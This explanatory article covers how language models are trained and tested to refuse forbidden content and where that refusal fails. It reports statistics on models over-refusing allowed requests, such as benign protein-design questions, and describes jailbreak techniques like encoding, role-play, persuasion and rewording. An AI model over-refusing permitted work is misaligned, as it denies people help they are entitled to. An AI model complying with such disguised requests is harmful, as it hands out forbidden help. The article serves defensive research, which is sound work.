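# Teaching a language model to refuse a category of content: how reliable it is, and why recognised manipulation can still succeed

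## Content policies, keyword filters and trained refusal

A content policy is a developer's written statement of what a language model may and may not help with. Such policies allow almost everything people ask of a chatbot and forbid help in a few categories, such as biological weapons or malware. Developers want the model to refuse, or decline to answer, requests in those categories. The question is whether they can train it to do so whatever form a request takes, including wordings nobody at the company foresaw, without also making it refuse the far larger number of people whose questions only sound similar.

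Content policies distinguish between kinds of request within a subject. Anthropic has published the cybersecurity policy for its model Claude Fable 5 (2026), which completely prohibits writing ransomware. The policy treats requests that serve both legitimate and harmful purposes as dual-use and divides them by risk. Penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses) is high-risk, and scanning publicly accessible systems is low-risk. Debugging and patching are classed as benign.

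A developer can enforce a policy like this in three places:

- A word filter compares the text with a list of forbidden terms and blocks whatever matches.
- Refusal training makes the model itself decline requests that the policy forbids.
- A classifier, a separate model or component, labels a request or an answer as allowed or forbidden according to its meaning.

Most large services combine several of these measures. A safeguard is any measure against misuse, including monitoring and account bans. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent.

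### How a model comes to refuse

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model produces refusals in the same way, refusing a request when the opening words of a refusal are more probable than the opening words of a helpful answer.

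Those probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's parameters (billions of numbers) to improve its predictions of the next token across a vast body of text, much of it from the web. The model learns what the text contains, including dangerous material, and nothing in this stage teaches it to withhold any of it. OpenAI found that an early version of GPT-4 responded helpfully even to unsafe requests.

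Further training turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers show it example conversations and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a person or a program scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Refusal training adds forbidden requests to this process and rewards the model for declining them. The Indian Express says companies show a system thousands of such requests so that it learns to recognise others, and calls the method only partly effective. The examples cover only some of the possible phrasings, and the model contains no list of forbidden subjects that anyone could check.

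### Why word lists fail in both directions

Anyone can read a word list, but the same word can have different meanings. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a set of test questions, contrasts "kill a Python process" (stopping a computer program) with "kill a person". A filter that checks only for the word "kill" must either block both or allow both.

Keyword filters have wrongly blocked harmless text for decades. In 1996, AOL's profanity filter kept people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene string of letters. In late 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that the name "David Mayer" cut conversations short. An Ars Technica report in the AI Incident Database traced this to a hard-coded filter that stopped the output when certain names appeared, whatever the context. OpenAI said a tool had mistakenly flagged the name for privacy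 protection, according to the Deccan Herald. OpenAI fixed the problem for that name, but other names continued to cut conversations short.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report how much a word list over-collects. They were filtering text related to biological weapons out of a model's training data, but the comparison also applies to chat requests. A language model drew up the list of terms, and the filter flagged any document that contained at least two of them. In the data for the last stage of training, the list alone flagged 9.36% of documents. When a small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, reviewed the flagged documents for meaning, the share marked for removal fell to 4.96%, so by the classifier's judgement nearly half of the flagged documents were fine. The list was still useful because simple string lookups cleared over 90%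 of documents, leaving the classifier only the rest to review.

Word lists also miss forbidden requests that contain no forbidden words, since a paraphrase can keep the meaning and change the vocabulary. Even with swear words, where the vocabulary is small, *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing* (2022) notes that people constantly create new forms to get past dictionary lookups. Requests for help with a weapon are harder to cover with a list because they have no fixed vocabulary.

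*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) gives a rough count of the unsafe text that gets through training-data filters. The audit ran three classifiers on 257,210 sentences that had passed a set of these filters, some of them word lists. Each classifier labelled between 3,921 and 10,800 of the sentences unsafe, or about 1.5% to 4.2%. Over two thirds of one classifier's unsafe labels concerned intellectual property and privacy, for which nobody had built a filter. But another classifier flagged 2,948 sentences for toxicity, which several of the filters do target. Classifiers also make mistakes, so these results show where they disagree with the filters, but don't prove that the filters missed unsafe text.

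### Judging meaning also goes wrong

A model trained to refuse can make the same mistakes as a keyword filter. *XSTest* contains 250 safe questions that use the vocabulary of unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe counterparts. Röttger and colleagues found that Meta's 2023 model Llama 2, run with its original system prompt (instructions given before the conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in safe contexts such as sports and video games. They call this lexical overfitting, meaning that the model was too sensitive to particular words and phrases. A model from Mistral had the opposite fault, refusing almost none of the safe questions but complying with even the most unsafe ones. GPT-4 did best, fully refusing 6.4% of the safe questions and all but one of the unsafe ones.

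Those results are three years old, and models have since learned to handle this kind of question. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), which ran ten public sets of prompts through six models, describes the classic over-refusal tests as close to saturated, so they are no longer useful for distinguishing between models. Harder material is still useful for this, as the protein-design results below show.

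Separate classifiers are also inconsistent. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, a 2024 comparison, Meta's classifier Llama Guard 3 missed 1% of the harmful prompts in one public test set and 50% in another. A single accuracy figure for a classifier therefore depends as much on the test set as on the classifier.

### The two errors, and why one rate is not enough

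A system that enforces a policy can err by giving forbidden help or by refusing allowed help (over-refusal). Eliminating either error is trivial if the other is ignored.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on protein-design requests in May 2026. The benign requests concern ordinary human proteins. A separate set of 15 requests is for plainly harmful work, which any well-aligned model should refuse. The table converts some of the refusal rates into counts out of 100 forbidden and 100 allowed requests, and adds two imaginary systems for comparison.

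| System | Forbidden requests answered (of 100) | Allowed requests refused (of 100) | Handled correctly (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary: refuses everything | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Imaginary: answers everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 0 | 92 | 108 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 0 | 77 | 123 |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 0 | 3 | 197 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 99 | 0 | 101 |

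On forbidden requests alone, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 look equally safe. On allowed requests alone, DeepSeek V3.2 looks flawless. To combine the two rates, Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J:

J = (share of forbidden requests refused) − (share of allowed requests refused)

J is 1 for a perfect system and 0 for both imaginary systems. On these figures, Grok 4.20 scores 0.97 and Kimi K2.6 scores 0.085, which is barely better than refusing everything.

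Fifteen forbidden requests is a small set to draw conclusions from, even with five trials of each. The service reported all of the Claude models' refusals on that set as content filtering, so the Claude row describes the whole product, including its filters, rather than the model's own trained judgement.

The score also depends on what counts as forbidden. *RefusalBench* includes dual-use requests, which have a legitimate research framing but concern toxins and dangerous pathogens. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 96% of the plainly harmful requests but only 17% of the dual-use ones. Weidener and colleagues treat refusal as the right answer in both cases when they compute J. This is debatable, because a developer might well want to help a researcher who studies a toxin. Whether the 17% is a failure depends on a policy that settles the matter. A yes-or-no count also hides the partial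 help, with caveats, that Gemini gave on another 64.3% of the dual-use requests.

A higher overall refusal rate does not necessarily mean a safer model, even within a single product line. In *RefusalBench*, total refusals rose from 75.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.9% for Opus 4.7. Both versions refused 100% of dual-use requests. Almost all of the increase came from benign requests, where refusals rose from 33.3% to 76.6%.

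Forbidden requests are also presumably rare in real traffic, so even a low over-refusal rate can mean that most refusals are mistakes. Suppose that 100 requests in 100,000 are forbidden, and that a system refuses all of them along with 3% of the rest. It then refuses 100 requests correctly and 2,997 wrongly, so about 97% of its refusals are mistakes. The share would be lower where most allowed requests, such as those about recipes and spreadsheets, look nothing like forbidden ones. It could be that high or higher for people such as biologists, whose allowed requests can closely resemble forbidden ones.

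### Three standards of "reliable"

A claim that refusal is reliable means little until it says against whom.

One standard is that the model refuses when ordinary users ask plainly for harmful content. *XSTest* and *RefusalBench* measure roughly this. Seven of the 19 models in *RefusalBench* refused the plainly harmful requests in every trial, while three refused in only one trial in 75. Developers can therefore meet this standard, though some have not met it or have not tried to.

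Casual bypass attempts, such as copying a known jailbreak from the internet or rewording the request a few times, are a harder test. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that obtain forbidden help or the share of forbidden requests for which at least one attempt does. The Indian Express reports that in 2025 researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 attacking six models. Over 80% of their attacks on models from Google and OpenAI succeeded, and their misinformation prompts worked every time on models from Meta and DeepSeek. Developers have since replaced most of those models.

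A determined expert is the hardest attacker to stop, because they have time, change approach in response to the defence and may need to succeed only once. The most useful thing such a person can find is a universal jailbreak, which works on most forbidden requests in a category. Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also runs a company that secures AI systems, told the newspaper that "determined individuals can bypass" the protections on AI systems in general, "sometimes without significant effort". The success rate on a fixed list of prompts is a poor guide to how well a system resists such attackers. It is more useful to know how many hours of skilled work a bypass takes and what the attacker gets from it.

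An attacker may be an expert in the harmful field, in manipulating language models, or in both. The distinction matters for biological weapons, for example, where a safeguard might stop a trained biologist who knows little about chatbots but fail against a skilled jailbreaker who knows no biology. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks treats the two kinds of expertise separately. It rates whether the output would help specialists in the harmful field or only novices, and how much skill with language models an attacker needs to use the jailbreak. It also rates how easily an attacker could obtain the technique, from needing months of specialist work to finding it already public. According to Kumari, in *Explained*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has released a similar framework.

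### Two meanings of "scalable"

"Scalable" sometimes means that a developer can add a new category with little work. Word lists are easy to extend in this way, though their usefulness is limited. Refusal training needs new examples and another round of training for each category. A classifier that takes the written policy as part of its input could, in principle, cover a new category as soon as someone adds a description of it to the policy. *CourtGuard* (2026) proposes a framework for adapting to policies in this way without training on them first.

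A model may not apply the policy it is given. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) tested models by having them judge content against one written criterion at a time. Some flagged harmless text with positive wording, and some blocked requests because they mentioned a harmful procedure, even though the criterion did not call for it. Such a block might be sensible under another policy, but a developer who relies on written criteria needs the model to follow the one it is given.

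The other meaning is that a safeguard holds up as models grow more capable. Even if error rates stay the same, each failure gives an attacker more capability. Anthropic rates a jailbreak partly by how much it lets an attacker do beyond what available tools already allow, so the same bypass counts as more severe on a model that can do what no other tool can.

For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic widened what it calls the safety margin, a band of benign and low-risk requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. This lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more harmless ones, and does not by itself make the system better at telling them apart. In high-risk security work, the same request may come from a criminal or a hired tester, and Anthropic expects to keep blocking both until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

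## How a written policy becomes trained behaviour

Before training starts, a developer has to turn its content policy into decisions about individual requests. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes doing this with two documents. A content policy sorted requests into categories, and a behaviour policy assigned each category a type of answer: a brief refusal, a gentler refusal for people who mention self-harm, or full compliance. Some categories existed only to identify permitted requests. For example, asking for a summary of a news report about a crime was allowed, while asking how to commit one was forbidden.

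Training methods differ in how much of the written policy reaches the model. In the simplest methods, people read the policy, and the model is trained only on their example answers or their choices between answers. Other methods use a model to grade answers against the rules. Deliberative alignment teaches the policy's text to the model that will talk to users.

An invented rule for a reading assistant shows what data each method produces:

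> Do not reveal the culprit in a mystery novel. You may do so if the user has finished the book. You may translate or shorten any text that the user supplies.

Suppose the novel is *Heron Street* and the murderer is the gardener. A reader on chapter 3 who asks who did it is making a forbidden request. A reader who has finished the book may ask about the gardener's motive, and a parent may ask whether the murder scene is too gory for a twelve-year-old.

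### Supervised examples of refusals

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs each request with the answer it wants, and training makes that answer more likely. For the spoiler rule, the training data would pair the chapter 3 question with a polite refusal and the other two questions with full answers. The data doesn't include the rule itself, so the model has to infer it from the examples.

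If the training file contains only refusals, the model gets no evidence of where the prohibition ends. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained each of two small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and alter) on 500 harmful requests, all paired with the same one-sentence refusal. The models were Meta's Llama 3 8B and Deepthought-8B, a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its reasoning (called a chain of thought) before it answers.

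Both models then refused every request in StrongREJECT, a public set of 313 harmful requests, when the requests were made plainly. They also resisted jailbreaks better. For Deepthought, the attack success rate, here the share of requests on which the attack obtained help, fell from 48.7% to 6.1% against persuasion and from 84.0% to 51.4% against an automated attack that repeatedly reworded the request. But both models became much less helpful on the safe questions in *XSTest*, which Jin and colleagues attribute to indiscriminate refusal.

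The choice of training requests therefore matters as much as the wording of the answers. Developers can train the model on past attacks (adversarial training), allowed requests that resemble forbidden ones, or disguised requests that should get the same answers as their plain versions (consistency training).

### Learning from human preferences

Comparing two answers is easier than writing a good one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes two answers to a request and a person marks the better one. The developer then trains a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a numerical score, to predict those choices. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, the usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends on the two scores:

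P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of 1 for answer A gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the language model's answers. A penalty, whose strength is set by a number β, keeps the language model close to its starting point. Without it, the language model could drift towards unusual answers that the reward model has not learned to score accurately.

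A labeller who has read the spoiler rule might compare two replies to the chapter 3 reader, one naming the gardener and one declining. The record holds the request, both replies and the labeller's choice, but not the reason for it, so the reward model could learn to score spoilers low or to score apologetic replies high.

Mu and colleagues had experienced annotators rate four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts, some forbidden and some allowed. The first model trained on the ratings was perfectly safe in testing but refused every allowed request. The instructions had asked for varied answers but did not specify how many allowed prompts should have a refusal among their answers, to be rated as bad. Only a third had one, so the safety data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. This data was only 1% of the reward model's training data, but it was enough to cause the excessive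 refusals. After the researchers added refusals as bad answers to the allowed prompts, the retrained model still refused 15.3% of allowed requests in a human evaluation.

Labellers can also fill gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions. In one of the OpenAI experiments, some labellers favoured replies that gave people in distress a US hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country.

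### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons but trains the language model on them directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It minimises this loss:

L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

- x is the request, y_w the answer that the labeller preferred and y_l the one they rejected.
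- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that a frozen copy from before this training assigns to it.
- β sets how strongly training holds the model near the frozen copy.
- σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number z into one between 0 and 1.
- E is the average over all comparisons in the data.

The loss comes from the reinforcement learning problem described above. The best solution to that problem multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this to express the reward through probabilities:

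r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The rescaling factor Z(x) is hard to compute, but it depends only on the request, so it cancels out of the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same request. Predicting which answer is preferred requires only that difference.

In the chapter 3 comparison, the model and its frozen copy start out identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the polite refusal 7.4 times as probable as before and the spoiler a twentieth as probable, the logarithms become about 2 and −3. With β set to 0.1, the difference of 5 is scaled to 0.5, so σ gives 0.62 and the loss falls to 0.47. The update also gives more weight to comparisons that the model still ranks wrongly.

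The loss makes rejected answers less probable, so the developer's choice of rejected answers matters. Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with reasoned refusals as the preferred answers and bare refusals as the rejected ones. The share of safe *XSTest* questions it answered rose slightly, from 88.0% to 88.8%. The rewording attack still succeeded on 37.8% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 30.5% after supervised training on the same kind of reasoned refusals. Jin and colleagues suggest that marking bare refusals as bad taught the model to refuse less.

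### Having a model apply the rules

Human preferences are slow to collect and go out of date when a policy changes. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human judgements of harm with those of a model guided by a written list of principles.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method with two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers a forbidden request, then is told to criticise and revise its answer according to a principle. The researchers ran this criticism and revision four times for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time, and fine-tuned a model on the revisions. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each request, and a grading model picks the better one according to a principle. The reward model learns harmlessness from these choices but still learns helpfulness from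 human choices. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as before.

For the spoiler rule, the initial reply names the gardener, the critique is that the reader is only on chapter 3, and the revision leaves the name out. The second stage might record the grader's estimate that the discreet reply has a 90% chance of being the better one. But the critique does not become training data. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) points out that the model is shown only the final answers, not the rules or the reasoning behind them.

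Crowdworkers judged the resulting model more harmless than one trained on human labels of harm. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the workers were told to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion. With too much training, the model also became preachy or added stock reassurances to its replies.

The principles were broad. One was to choose the answer that was less harmful and more like what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. Mu and colleagues object that such wording leaves the definition of harm to the grading model. Such a principle would not lead a grader to apply the spoiler rule, since naming a fictional murderer harms nobody. Specialised policies have to spell out what they prohibit. Anthropic later used more detailed constitutions to train separate classifiers.

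Rule-based rewards, the method that Mu and colleagues propose, divide a policy into statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains an apology" or "criticises the user". They found that models judge narrow statements like these more accurately than they rate an answer against a whole policy. A grading model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the reward becomes:

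total reward = helpfulness reward + w_1φ_1 + w_2φ_2 + … + w_Nφ_N

Each φ is one of these estimates or a combination of several, and each w is its weight. The researchers fit the weights so that good answers outrank flawed ones, and this fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. Reinforcement learning then uses the total directly.

For the reader on chapter 3, the rules would rank a polite refusal above a scolding one, and both above an answer that names the gardener. For the reader who has finished the book, they would rank a full discussion above any refusal. If the developer later decided to allow spoilers for books over a century old, it could edit the ranking rules and the grader's instructions instead of asking people to relabel thousands of answers.

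In the human evaluation, the model trained with rule-based rewards refused 3.0% of allowed requests, compared with 15.3% for the model trained on human ratings. But 2.7% of its answers contained disallowed content, while none of the other model's did. Mu and colleagues combine the two measures into an F1 score, on which the rule-based model scored 97.1 and the other 91.7.

That score gives safety and helpfulness equal weight, but a developer could reasonably choose rule-based rewards for profanity and still prefer the more cautious human-data model for biological weapons. On 790 unsafe prompts from a public collection of chat logs, the rule-based model produced disallowed content 4.0% of the time and the human-data model 0.2%, according to the study's own grader. With two other automated graders, the figures were 4% to 5% and about 1%.

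### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024 for its o-series reasoning models. Guan and colleagues argue that earlier methods make a model infer the policy from examples and then answer without time to think. Their method instead teaches the model to recall the relevant policy and reason about it before answering. It has four steps:

1. Generate reasoning that cites the policy. The developer takes a reasoning model that has had no safety training and gives it a request, the policy for that request's category and an instruction to cite the relevant passages. For the chapter 3 reader, the model might quote the ban on revealing culprits, check the exception for people who have finished the book, find that it does not apply and write a polite refusal.
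2. Filter the results. A judge model, also given the policy, scores each chain of thought and answer several times. The developer uses the lowest score, since a single reading may miss a fault, and discards weak examples. This should remove a chain of thought that misapplies the translation exception, or an answer that names the gardener after sound reasoning.
3. Fine-tune without the policy in the prompt. Each training example now contains the reader's original question, the chain of thought that quotes the rule, and the answer. Because the prompt no longer includes the rule, the model has to learn to recall it.
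4. Apply reinforcement learning. The model answers more requests, and the judge scores the answers against the policy. The judge does not see the chain of thought at this stage. Guan and colleagues hid it so that training would not directly reward reasoning for looking good, which might encourage deceptive reasoning.

Putting all the detailed policies into every conversation, instead of training the model on them, would not work because together they would not fit into its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). The policy for a single category is 5,000 to 10,000 tokens long. Guan and colleagues gave summaries of all the policies to a model without safety training. It followed the policies less reliably than a model trained by the full method, and did worst on the required style of answer.

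#### Results against GPT-4o

OpenAI compared three o-series models with GPT-4o, its main model without this training. All four models are now old, so their scores are evidence about the method, not about current products. Higher scores are better on every measure.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult forbidden requests from real users: no violation | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
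| StrongREJECT jailbreaks: safety against the most effective attacks | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| *XSTest*: safe questions not refused | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Requests that OpenAI's policy allows: not refused | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Translating or analysing disallowed text that the user supplies: not refused | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The jailbreak score counts only the most effective 10% of techniques for each request, so a model cannot score well just by resisting weak attacks. In a separate human review of 60 forbidden requests combined with 35 techniques, o1 scored 0.92 and GPT-4o 0.35, close to the automated results.

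The o-series models made fewer errors of both kinds than GPT-4o. The later o3-mini did better than o1 on difficult forbidden requests but worse against jailbreaks.

These models also differed from GPT-4o in their general reasoning ability, so the table does not isolate the effect of the method. An experiment with a variant of the smaller o1-mini comes closer to doing so. Leaving safety data out of either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning gave results between those of the full method and no safety training, so both stages contributed. The full method also increased over-refusal in that experiment. Models trained without deliberative alignment can also do well on this jailbreak test. In the human review, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.90, almost the same as o1.

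Guan and colleagues also checked whether the model's reasoning referred to the right part of the policy. It did on 75% of requests that called for a plain refusal, compared with 27% for a model without safety training. It did on 91% of requests that called for a safe completion, which is a limited or supportive answer in place of a refusal.

The training carried over to some forms of request it had not covered. One model was trained without safety examples in encoded text or in languages other than English. It scored 0.97 on encoded jailbreaks and 0.69 on jailbreaks in other languages, about the same as a model trained on all the data. Both still failed on about three in ten jailbreaks in other languages.

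### Long codes or worked cases

OpenAI applied this method to some of the strongest reasoning models of the time. Jin and colleagues tested how well it suits weaker, open-weight models. They compared a long code covering twelve categories of harm with a short code accompanied by worked cases. For the spoiler rule, a long code would add clauses on sequels, film versions and book reviews. A short code would keep the rule to one sentence and add a few example decisions, such as agreeing to help a book-club host who has read the novel and is writing discussion questions.

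They first put each version into the prompt without any further training. The table gives attack success rates on StrongREJECT, as percentages of requests.

| Model and added policy | Plain requests | Rewording attack | Persuasion attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, none | 0.6 | 44.4 | 19.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, long code | 2.6 | 78.3 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, short code and cases | 0.3 | 72.2 | 55.6 |
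| Llama 3 70B, none | 1.3 | 33.6 | 39.3 |
| Llama 3 70B, long code | 0.6 | 58.5 | 51.1 |
| Llama 3 70B, short code and cases | 0.0 | 55.2 | 38.8 |
| Deepthought-8B, none | 6.2 | 84.0 | 48.7 |
| Deepthought-8B, long code | 1.6 | 55.8 | 26.9 |
| Deepthought-8B, short code and cases | 0.3 | 48.4 | 19.8 |

The long code helped Deepthought, the reasoning model, but made both Llama models easier to jailbreak. It also made all three less helpful on safe questions. Jin and colleagues think a long list leads models to match requests against its entries, so they refuse harmless questions that contain alarming words and miss harms that the list leaves out.

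Worked cases did better than the long code in every column, but Llama 3 8B resisted both attacks best with no added policy. Because the version with cases is also shorter, the comparison cannot separate the effect of adding cases from the effect of dropping the long code.

The next experiment trained Llama 3 8B and Deepthought on 500 examples of each kind of reasoning. Training with cases again did better than training with codes, though the gap was small for Deepthought under the rewording attack, which succeeded 78.6% of the time with cases and 79.9% with codes. Training on bare refusals gave the lowest attack success rate in three of the four combinations of model and attack, but it made the models less helpful, as described earlier.

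Jin and colleagues recommend case-augmented deliberative alignment (CADA), which adds reinforcement learning. The model receives a reward of −1 for complying with a harmful request, 0 for refusing without reasoning and 1 for refusing with reasoning. A penalty keeps the trained model close to the original. Training used 500 harmful requests and no safe ones.

CADA cut the success rate of the rewording attack on Llama 3 8B from 44.4% to 20.4%, and of the persuasion attack from 19.4% to 8.1%. The rewording attack still succeeded 76.2% of the time against Deepthought, down from 84.0%. The share of safe *XSTest* questions answered rose from 88.0% to 89.1% for Llama, about three more of the 250 questions, and from 88.8% to 91.2% for Deepthought, about six more. Scores on general tests of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge barely changed.

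These results, which Jin and colleagues published at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, support using cases to train small models. They do not show that cases would have worked better for o1. The final comparison was between CADA and other ways of training on cases, not reinforcement learning with the long code, and it used models far weaker than OpenAI's.

### What a new category costs

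The methods shift work from labelling answers to writing rules and checking automated judgements. The table gives the amounts used in the studies above. Those amounts cover several categories at once, so they are a better guide to the kind of work involved than to how much work a single new category would take.

| Method | What people supply | What models generate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised refusals | Requests and the desired answers; 500 requests and one stock refusal in the small-model study | Nothing, unless a model drafts the answers |
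| Human preferences, with a reward model or DPO | Ratings of four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts in the OpenAI study | The answers that people rate |
| Constitutional AI | 16 principles and 42,496 prompts, with no labels for harm | Another 140,335 prompts, four revisions of each answer and 182,831 comparisons |
| Rule-based rewards | A detailed policy, ranking rules and labels for 518 answers | Four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts, and all the grading during training |
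| Deliberative alignment | A policy of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens for each category | Reasoning, answers and grades |
| CADA | A short code and worked cases | Category labels for 500 existing requests, and the reasoning and refusals |

Rule-based rewards can greatly reduce the number of human labels needed. Mu and colleagues trained a mid-sized model with ordinary preference training, using the same number of human-labelled answers that the rule-based method needed (518). It achieved an F1 score of 81.5, compared with 94.1 for the rule-based method. Reducing the number of labels matters most where labelling needs rare expertise. Guan and colleagues note that fewer people are qualified to label a model's answers as its abilities grow, and propose reserving experts for evaluation.

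Automated labels contain errors. Human labellers agreed with OpenAI's automated labeller on only 85% of the prompts it marked as allowed. Accuracy also depends on the grading model. The smallest one tested judged 43.8% of the true-or-false statements correctly, and the largest judged 93.6% correctly. Someone who understands the new category still has to find these mistakes.

Synthetic data can also be hard to produce for the categories that matter most. When Jin and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to generate policy-based reasoning for 135 requests about weapons of mass destruction, only one example passed the quality filter, compared with 45 when they used Deepthought. A developer with a weak model may therefore have to write examples by hand or get them from a stronger model.

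A changed policy needs another round of training, even when the training data is easy to produce. OpenAI changed its guidelines for safe completions between o1-preview and o1. When Guan and colleagues tested both models against the new guidelines for conversations about self-harm, o1 followed the required style 92% of the time, compared with 1% for o1-preview.

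## Where refusal fails to carry over from its training examples

Developers train refusal on a limited set of requests, most of them plain questions to a chatbot. Refusal often weakens when people make the same request in another language or style, or give it to a model that operates software instead of chatting.

### Two causes

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why a model may refuse a plain request and comply with a disguised one.

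Wei and colleagues call one way that refusal training fails "competing objectives". Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, for following instructions and for refusing forbidden requests. An attacker can word a request so that a refusal would break a harmless-looking instruction or be an implausible continuation of the text, and the model may then comply. Part of the conflict comes from the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point during reinforcement learning, because the model hardly refused anything at that point. Wei and colleagues therefore doubt that making models larger will solve the problem.

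"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" tested whether attacks succeed by creating a conflict between following instructions and refusing, changing only the part of each attack that created the conflict. One attack obtained help from GPT-4 on 22% of 32 forbidden requests, but on only 6% when a neutral instruction replaced the one that made refusal implausible. Reversing the instructions in another attack reduced its success rate from 25% to 0%.

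The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a model can understand requests in forms it was never trained to refuse. When the researchers put the 32 requests into a standard text encoding, GPT-4 helped with 34% of them and Claude v1.3 with 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo helped with only 3%, mostly because it could not read the encoded text, so in this test greater capability made a model easier to attack.

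Developers can train a model to resist a disguise they know about. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, and there is some evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. But it also refused a harmless question framed as role-play. And for each of the three models and each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks worked.

Those models are three years old, and newer ones resist some of the same disguises. For example, models trained with OpenAI's deliberative alignment resisted encoded jailbreaks even without encoded examples in training. Disguises in ordinary prose still work some of the time. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), Han, Fujimoto and colleagues sent 100 reworded harmful requests to three newer open-weight models, which complied with 32% to 38% of them.

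### Other languages

Most refusal data is in English. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested whether English data is enough for other European languages. They started from versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusal behaviour other developers had removed, so that any refusals would come from the new training. They then trained these models with direct preference optimisation, using a refusal as the preferred answer to each forbidden request and a harmful reply as the rejected one.

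The RefusEU dataset has 2,889 training requests and 1,400 test requests in each of 12 languages. The table shows the average percentage of test requests that got a harmful answer. The high-resource languages, which have plenty of training text, are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The low-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Refusal training | 8B model, high-resource | 8B model, low-resource | 70B model, high-resource | 70B model, low-resource |
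|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusal removed) | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All 12 languages | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Meta's original training | 2.0 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 4.4 |

Refusal training in English largely carried over to other languages, but it left clear gaps in the 70B model, which gave harmful answers to 0.05% of the English requests and 19.8% of the Slovenian ones. Training on all 12 languages cut the Slovenian figure to 1.5%.

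The all-language version also had twelve times as many examples as the English one, which may explain some of its advantage. Quantity probably doesn't explain all of it, because six times as much data from high-resource languages still left the low-resource average at 5.2%.

In the 8B model, by contrast, English-only training protected the low-resource languages better than balanced training did. But this model often stopped answering in the user's language, and the share of replies in the right language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. It may have learned a stock refusal that it gave regardless of the user's language. OpenAI's newer open-weight model gpt-oss-20b had the lowest rates of the existing models in the study, never above 2%, and it almost always refused with the same English sentence.

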